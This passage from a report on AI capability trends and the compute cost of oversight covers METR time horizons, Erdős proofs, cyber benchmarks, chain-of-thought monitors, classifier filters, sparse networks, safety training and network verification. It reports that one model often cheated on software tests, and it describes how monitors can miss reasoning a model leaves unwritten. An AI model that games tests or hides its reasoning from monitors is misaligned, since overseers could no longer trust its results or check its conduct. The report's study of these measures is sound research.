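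Horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks than the figures above, gives 50% horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. These values are approximate, because METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026 and had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and its estimated horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

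METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. But the largest models still did poorly on work that called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

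Horizons are also shorter for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The 50% horizon is therefore around two to four hours, far below a working week. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to apply METR's hours directly to office work, though OpenAI's figures still show fast improvement.

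### Open problems in mathematics

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, and more than 600 remain unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test made up of 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem and stops after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work.

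A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five in all.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
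| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The question is whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that it need not be.

About 98% of the more than $220,000 spent went on failed attempts, and the successful ones cost about $4,600 together. OpenAI's figure is much lower, which may be because it leaves out failed attempts on other problems. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's statement that the tokens needed to solve ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the expected cost at about $10,000 per solution under the standard budget,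 including failures.

More attempts helped with some problems and not with others. Astra never solved 63 of the problems. Epoch AI tried 56 of these two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. If all 172 had the same chance of success, that chance is probably below 2%, so finding further solutions by repetition alone would take many attempts per solution.

The scores of 3% and 0% don't establish that Astra is better than the other four models, because a model that fails on all 68 problems could still have a true success rate of about 4%. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten tries, never for more than $271, while the other models failed in all eight of theirs.

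Epoch AI didn't test a small model. Those four failures make it seem unlikely that one would succeed, but they don't rule it out, because Lean can identify a correct proof among any number of wrong ones. At the August 2025 price mentioned earlier, $300 would buy about two billion output tokens from GPT-OSS-20B. A single copy writing 200 tokens a second would produce only about 52 million within the 72-hour limit, costing about $7. A fair test would therefore run many copies at once. The nearest comparison is NaturalReasoning, which uses questions with known answers and on which the best small model trailed the frontier by 18 points.

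The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, the written argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the argument relied on.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI's five solutions therefore understate what the largest developers can do when they set their own budgets.

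### Operating a computer

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks using ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These times come from OpenAI's own simulations.

Astra did better than Sol in about half the time, so a longer run can't explain its lead. But it may have used about as much computing power. Adamczewski and Bloom put its price per token at about twice Sol's, so if both models generate tokens at the same speed, a task would cost roughly the same with either.

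Even Astra fails more than a quarter of these tasks. A person watching the screen can correct a wrong click, but an unattended agent may carry the error through the rest of the job. The comparison includes no small model, so the evidence that computer use needs a large one is weak. However, small models' low scores on multi-step assistant tasks suggest they would struggle here too.

### Cybersecurity

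The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on defined technical exercises. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The comparison covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

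On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older. The lag was longer on a 32-step exercise in a simulated network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leading models in cybersecurity. V4-Pro's lag on long exercises is therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range.

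AISI also raised the limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, and the same closed models still matched the open ones. On the long exercise, where each run could use 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled with tokens left. AISI doesn't know whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

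Open models were far cheaper on work they could already do. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run of the long exercise cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. Those extra runs would help only if some got past the point where V4-Pro usually stops.

These are large open-weight models, so a model that fits on a home computer may be much further behind. AISI also warns that open models may not catch up as quickly with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest gains it has seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that American government tests also show a gap, with Chinese models improving but consistently behind American ones.

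### What a larger inference budget buys

METR tested how much progress AI models could make for a given budget in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Six models each received up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%.

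*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks. Its formula converts a score s to odds, s/(1 − s). Each doubling of running time multiplies these odds by 2^κ, where κ depends on the model and the type of task. Starting from a score of 40%, a model with κ = 0.2 would reach 43% after one doubling, and a model with κ = 0.6 would reach 50%. Two models with similar early scores can therefore end with very different scores, as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in formal mathematics.

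Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 as running time grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Over the same runs, the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. Zheng and colleagues used this pattern to design a rule for stopping runs that no longer seem worth continuing. In replays of past runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. A small developer with a fixed budget could use such a rule to move money from stalled runs to promising ones.

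### Training compute, inference compute or better methods

Inference compute is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because an evaluator can give every model the same budget. When Epoch AI did this, Astra kept its lead. More inference does help. Astra went from two solved problems to five when Epoch AI spent about eleven times as much on it. But extra inference doesn't make up for a weaker model. The open models AISI tested stayed behind even when it gave them twenty times as many tokens.

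Another test removes most of the inference compute by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's 50% time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes under that restriction. An earlier study using the same tasks had predicted a horizon of just over 7 minutes by 2028. Some of Astra's advantage must therefore come from training.

Separating the effect of the amount of training compute from that of training quality is much harder, because companies rarely disclose either and a new model usually changes both. The speed of progress on long tasks is evidence against scale alone as the explanation. The horizon grew 5.3-fold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. At the rate the scaling law implies, achieving that only through fewer errors per step would have taken more than 10,000 times the effective compute,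 but the fast-growing developer in the "Meek Models" calculation gains only about sevenfold in that time. Training aimed at long tasks and better repair of mistakes are more plausible causes.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 to reinforcement learning. The post predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If this is right, the gains from the new method were partly gains from scale, because the method worked by using more training compute.

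Rankings also change with the subject. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A difference in total compute can't by itself explain this reversal, so the choice of training data and tasks must matter. None of these comparisons measures the contribution of scale, which would require training models of several sizes by the same method and giving them the same inference budget on long tasks.

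### How long each advantage lasts

An advantage that depends on inference spending shrinks as prices fall. If the cost of a given result keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, Epoch AI's $220,000 search would cost $22,000 to $44,000 a year later. New methods can spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI fully released o1. On general tests, an advantage in training compute has sometimes lasted less than half a year. Five months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched it on such tests with far less compute.

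On long tasks, a system a few months behind the leader is much less capable. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a system four months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind about a quarter as long. In 2025, models that fit on one gaming card trailed the leader by 6 to 12 months on general tests. If they trail by as much on long tasks, which nobody has established, they could handle tasks between a third and a tenth as long. That ratio would stay constant as both improved, but the difference in hours would keep growing.

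No cheaper system has a published OSWorld 2.0 score, so it is unclear how long Astra's lead in computer use will last. Astra's results on the Erdős problems date only from September 2026. Later models will be harder to compare on those problems because their training data may include the published solutions. Evaluators can exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends, but that leaves fewer problems to compare.

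## What oversight and guardrails cost in capability and computing power

Developers usually fall behind the largest systems because they lack money or chips, but they can also choose to give up some capability or use extra compute to get a system that people can check and control more easily. Researchers have studied four ways to do this: running a model whose written reasoning is easier to follow, surrounding a model with filters, building a network with far fewer internal connections, and training a model to refuse harmful requests. The compute these methods add ranges from under 1% of inference compute to a thousandfold increase.

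### Reasoning that a monitor can follow

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. A *monitor*, usually a second language model, can read this text and look for signs of trouble, such as a plan to pass a coding test by tampering with it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses *monitorability* to mean how well a monitor can predict some chosen property of a model's behaviour. The score multiplies two shares:

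monitorability = (share of real cases caught) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

OpenAI tested how well monitors work in 24 environments. In some of them, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can detect from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. In almost every setting, monitors that had access to the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. In a test of flattery, however, even the reasoning provided little useful information.

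OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems in mathematics, science and coding, and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token it writes, so it can work out more of an answer internally, where a monitor that reads only text can't see it. A smaller model has to write more steps to reach the same result.

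OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for both the extra inference compute and the lost capability that come with making a model easier to monitor. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters answers a question after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model with 10 billion needs 20,000 tokens to do equally well. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the large model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the small one uses twice as much, 4 × 10^14. With 4 × 10^14 FLOP, the large model could have reasoned for 2,000 tokens and probably done slightly better than the small one. That difference is the capability part of the tax. OpenAI describes it as small but doesn't give a typical size.

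The monitor also uses compute. If it too has 10 billion parameters, it uses another 4 × 10^14 FLOP to read the small model's 20,000 tokens, but only 2 × 10^13 to read the large model's 1,000. With monitoring included, the small model in this example uses about 3.6 times as much compute per answer as the large one at low effort. The small model's user may also wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. Even if the small model writes five times as many tokens per second, it takes four times as long to finish.

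OpenAI also trained each size only once, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the pattern. The medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, which suggests that these differences matter. The capability tests covered mostly the same subjects as the training, and a small model might lose more capability on unfamiliar work.

Some ways of improving a monitor may take less computing power. OpenAI asked the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had actually used a hint. The monitor's predictions improved when it also read the reasoning from this follow-up, especially if the model had originally reasoned very little. The developer needs the extra computing power only for answers that require a closer look. OpenAI calls these follow-up results preliminary. Giving the monitor more reasoning effort also helped.

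Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to predict which models will be easy to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. Capability and monitorability did not consistently rise together, as they would have if better reasoning naturally became more readable. In the smaller model, they rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other subjects. In the larger model, the relation was negative in mathematics and positive in coding.

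The training data had a clearer effect. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, code and science, its monitorability peaked at 0.54. Adding tasks that require following precise instructions raised the peak to 0.63. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same addition raised the peak from 0.42 to 0.50. Adding these tasks after the other training instead gave peaks of 0.64 for the larger model and 0.57 for the smaller one.

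These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because Xiong and colleagues tracked models during training, while OpenAI compared models of different sizes at equal capability. They do show that a small model isn't automatically easy to monitor, since the smaller of the two had the lower peak, although its earlier training also differed. The effect of training on long chains of thought is also unclear. OpenAI worries that limits on reasoning length could teach a model to write down less of its reasoning, but Xiong and colleagues found that a higher limit could improve performance while reducing the gain in monitorability.

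OpenAI found that monitorability changed little during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that much larger runs could reduce it. Developers therefore need to measure monitorability again for each new model, including any small model they choose for its readable reasoning.

### Filters around a model

A filter works without changing the model. A separate *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, checks the user's request and the model's answer and stops the exchange if either looks dangerous. Running the classifier takes extra computation, and it refuses some legitimate requests by mistake.

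*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical weapons. The team wrote lists of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it called a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples of both. One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer after every token, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through without making users wait for the full text. Together they increased inference compute by 23.7% and raised the share of requests refused on Anthropic's Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points.

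A year later, Anthropic had developed filters that needed much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. In the table, the older design's computing power is set to 100.

| Design | Compute used for filtering | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% |
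| A small classifier first, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The *probe* in the last design is a simple classifier that takes numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion FLOP per token.

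In the last design, nearly all the remaining computing power goes to the exchanges that the probe passes on, about 5.5% of all exchanges. In the third design, every exchange goes through a small classifier that uses a third as much computing power as the larger one, and about 10% go on to the larger one. The third design therefore uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's computing power per exchange, compared with 0.055 in the last design. This explains the roughly eightfold reduction.

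The new design uses 3.5% as much compute as the older filters, not 3.5% of the main model's compute. If the older filters added 23.7% to inference compute, the new design adds about 0.8%. This is only an estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues built their version of the older design from different models.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. The new rate of 0.05% is about an eighth of the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 study. But in the 2026 comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the improvement was about a third. The third design refused even fewer requests than the newest one, so if the traffic was comparable, an operator could prevent about 140 refusals per million requests by spending eight times as much on filtering.

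Anthropic tested the new system for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without affecting users. Some of the requests it flagged were presumably dangerous, so the 0.05% flag rate overstates how many legitimate requests it would block. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist may get far more refusals than the average user.

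Filtering adds proportionally more compute when the main model is small. A classifier with 4 billion parameters that reads every token adds about 1% to the compute of a dense model with 405 billion parameters, but 50% to that of a model with 8 billion. If a probe screens exchanges first and sends only 5.5% of them to the classifier, the 50% falls to under 3%. The probe needs access to the main model's internal activations, so a developer can add one to an open-weight model but not to a model available only through another company's service.

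### Networks with fewer connections

Monitors and filters check what a model writes. Developers can also build a model whose internal workings people can trace. In an ordinary network, each artificial neuron connects to thousands of others and may take part in many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to tell what any one connection does.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most connections have a strength, or weight, of exactly zero. After each training update, the team kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. It gradually reduced the number it kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

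The team then looked for the *circuit* behind each of 20 simple Python code-completion tasks, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task to a fixed standard. They removed as many units as possible, replacing each one's output with its average value. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

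One circuit, made up of nine connections, determines whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second detects whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. Tracing each of three such circuits took a researcher about a day.

This kind of understanding can help researchers predict a model's failures. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and a test confirmed this. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

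Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers, so they save little time when most of the entries are zero. Many neurons also stop working during training, and better methods might fix that.

If the same ratio held for a model as capable as Llama 3 8B, training would take between 7 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure is more than the largest known training run used. Running the model would take 1.6 to 16 trillion FLOP per token, compared with 0.8 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer with that much compute could train and run a far more capable ordinary model.

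Money alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists the same limit and the heavy demand for compute.

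Researchers may be able to use sparse models without replacing ordinary ones. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translated between the two. They altered the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type. A developer could use this method to study one important behaviour, such as deception, and would need extra computing power for the sparse model only during the study. Barez and colleagues describe work that limits how many earlier words each part of an existing model draws on. Performance stays close to the original, but this simplifies only one part of the network.

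### What safety training takes away

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This can make a model worse at ordinary work, because the same weights serve both purposes. The loss is called the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*:

safety tax = score before safety training − score after it

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any improvement as a tax of zero, while other researchers let the tax become negative. Counting improvements as zero raises the average tax. If safety training had no real effect and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the average tax would still be about 0.4 points.

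Some measured losses in capability are severe. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge but responded safely to only 38.3% of the prompts in three safety tests. They trained it separately on three published sets of safety examples, then repeated the training with examples the model had rewritten in its own words.

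| Safety examples | Tax with original examples | Tax with rewritten examples | Safe responses with original examples | Safe responses with rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.3 points | 9.1 points | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 points | 13.7 points | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 36.7 points | 15.5 points | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Xie and colleagues suspected that the model lost ability because it had to imitate examples written by people or other models, which were unlike its own text. Rewriting the examples recovered 77% of the lost ability for DirectRefusal, which supports this idea, but only 20% for STAR-1, so differences in style can't be the whole explanation.

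Rewriting also made DirectRefusal less safe. Its safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, which means that unsafe responses became about seven times as common. R1-ACT scored 98.4% on three safety tests, but on a fourth it still produced harmful content in 40% of its responses, with or without rewriting. A developer who used only the first three tests would greatly overestimate how much safer the model had become.

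The drop in scores after safety training may partly reflect the test conditions. The evaluation stopped each response at 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and this limit may have cut off some answers. Even before safety training, the reasoning model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary model of the same size. If safety training changed the length of the reasoning, it could have changed the score without changing what the model knew.

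*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed pattern in two ordinary chat models. After two stages of safety training, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% to 43.3% on an instruction-following test, but only from 71.1% to 69.0% on MMLU, and its GPQA score rose from 22.9% to 26.9%. A single figure for the tax would hide most of these differences. Both models had already been through their developers' own post-training, so the results show the effect of an additional round.

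The team reduced the loss by changing how each training update works. Training calculates a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The method also calculates gradients on a few hundred examples of general tasks and removes any part of the safety update that lies in the same directions. Suppose an update would move the weights three units in a direction that affects general ability and four units in one that doesn't. The method keeps only the four-unit move. For small updates, this makes 16/25, or 64%, of the progress on safety that the full update would make, because 4² = 16 and 3² + 4² = 25.

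With this change, Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score recovered to 57.7%, but its score on one safety test fell from 99.9% to 94.5%, and on another from 59.4% to 45.8%. Qwen2.5-7B did better. Its instruction-following score, which had fallen from 64.3% to 51.9%, returned to 64.0%. One of its safety scores rose slightly and the other fell by about two points, but the model still lost nearly three points on MMLU.

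The new method requires modest extra computation. In the team's cost comparison, it took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain safety training and over four hours for mixing in general training examples, a common remedy. The new method processed 4.4 million tokens, while Meta used 15 trillion to train Llama 3 8B.

Sun, Liu and colleagues use a related method in *SAVeR²*, but remove part of the safety update only when it would make reasoning worse. They claim that this effectively eliminates the safety tax in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, but their mathematics rules out harm only for very small updates, and errors can build up over many larger ones. The method also trains the model on reasoning problems, so a steady reasoning score could combine a loss from safety training with a gain from the extra practice.

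It isn't clear whether guardrails reduce capability more in small models than in large ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced instruction-following scores by 6.5, 2.2 and 1.1 points, respectively, so the loss shrank as the models grew. Training on example answers alone reduced the scores by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. The training method matters at least as much as size in this range.

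### The four prices compared

| Method | Extra compute | Lost capability or refused requests | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model with longer reasoning (OpenAI) | More for each answer; no typical figure | A small loss in mathematics, science and coding | Models across a 100-fold range of pretraining compute, one run per size |
| Filters (Sharma and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues) | 23.7% of inference in 2025; roughly 0.8% in 2026 | 0.38 points more refusals in 2025; 0.05% of requests in 2026 | Real traffic to Anthropic's models |
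| Weight-sparse networks (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times, for training and running | None at equal prediction quality, if the developer can pay | Simple Python tasks; up to tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Safety training (Xie and colleagues; Sun, Zhang and colleagues) | A small one-off cost | 9 to 39 points on average in one reasoning model; mixed results in chat models | Models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters |

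### Whether capability can be exchanged for safety

A developer can give up some capability or compute in exchange for specific protections, and this tradeoff is clearest for filters. *The Price of Progress* found that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. If that continues, it would offset the 23.7% overhead of the first filters in five to seven weeks and the 0.8% overhead of the newer ones in a day or two. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a company to leave out such a filter, though refusals could be a stronger reason for a chemistry service.

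The capability lost to safety training can also be measured, but it varies too much for one model's result to apply to another. Xie and colleagues' results differed by more than 20 points depending on which examples they used. A developer has to test its own model before and after training, using several safety tests and the tasks its customers care about. For readable reasoning, only the direction of the trade-off has much support so far, and a developer would have to work out its size for its own models.

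Some measures improve both safety and capability. For a given model, longer reasoning usually gives better answers and is easier to monitor. A trade-off appears only when the developer must choose whether to use the extra compute on a large model or a small one. Xiong and colleagues trained models on instruction-following tasks together with other subjects, which made the models easier to monitor while their general performance also rose. Replacing careless safety training with a better method can also restore capability with little or no loss of safety, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of what developers call a tax is therefore avoidable, and it makes sense to remove that part before giving up any useful ability.

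Other protections are unavailable no matter how much compute or capability a developer gives up. No developer can get a full account of how a frontier model works, even by spending more or accepting a somewhat weaker model, because the sparse networks that people can trace are still tiny. Monitors also can't read reasoning steps that a model never writes down. A smaller model may leave fewer steps unwritten, but that doesn't necessarily make it less dangerous. The figures above also leave out the cost of delaying a product's release, which can matter more to a company than the compute.

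## Whether smaller systems are safer

Smaller AI systems with a narrow job and few permissions are often safer, but size alone is a poor guide to safety. Small language models often comply with harmful requests that larger ones refuse, and some specialised models cause concern even though they took little compute to train.

### The case for small and narrow systems

A system can't do more damage than its abilities and permissions allow. In AISI's 32-step network exercise, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled partway through. A model that stalls there can't complete such an attack, even if it never refuses a request. But this limit rises over time. Models that fit on one gaming graphics card have trailed the leading models by 6 to 12 months, so a small model may soon have abilities that only the largest had a year earlier.

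It is easier to limit an AI system's permissions when its job is narrow. A weather model produces a forecast and has no email account, web browser or command line. A small language model with access to a company's files and email can do damage in many more ways.

Narrow systems are also easier to test, because the tester can list the kinds of input and usually knows the right output. There are far too many possible texts to test a language model this way. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 texts of ten tokens. A small language model accepts as many texts as a large one with the same vocabulary, so it is no easier to test in this respect.

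### Proving that a network behaves correctly

For some small networks with narrow inputs, engineers can replace testing with *formal verification*, which proves that a network has some property for every input in a chosen region instead of checking one input at a time. For example, they might prove that a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is close and directly ahead, whatever the exact positions and speeds.

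Most verifiers start with the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network can take. If even the worst possible output has the property being checked, the proof is complete. But these ranges tend to be too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so each result lies between −2 and 2. Their sum is always twice the first input, so it also lies between −2 and 2, but a verifier that keeps only the separate ranges gets −4 to 4. In a deep network, such overestimates build up until the verifier can't prove properties that are true.

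Better verifiers track how each number depends on the original inputs and split hard problems into cases. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, and a verifier can treat these two cases separately to get tighter ranges in each. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of cases. Verifiers can usually rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

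### The sizes that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verification tools performed on standard problems. In the table, "settled" means the winning tool either proved the property or found an input that violates it.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
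| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advising aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Predicting power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Labelling images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Llama 3 8B has about 58 times as many. The problems set for the classifier concern changes to the pixels of particular images. Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's image-labelling transformers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and Llama 3 8B has more than 100,000 times as many. Their designers deliberately gave them few layers, and they label only about 60% of images correctly.

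More hardware makes room for larger networks but doesn't stop the number of cases from growing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split one wide network between two chips, which almost halved the memory each chip needed, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

One of the competition's image tests shows how extra size can make proofs harder. Its designers trained two networks, one wider than the other, to keep the same label when every pixel changes slightly. The wider network labelled 85.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the narrower one. But the share of images whose label the verifier could also prove stable fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. Over the same images, the share of proof attempts that ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. The wider network may therefore have been just as stable, but its stability was harder to prove. In two similar comparisons, width made little difference.

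Even a complete proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. A proof that an image keeps its label doesn't show that the label is right. Verification tools also make mistakes. One leading tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winning tool gave one.

The sentence classifier shows why proofs about small networks don't easily extend to chatbots. It detects, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A larger language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. Even for this network, the best tools proved only 418 of the 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 662. Its designers suggest that verified networks could screen what reaches a larger model, like the filters described earlier, but the larger model would remain unverified.

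### Proofs in aviation

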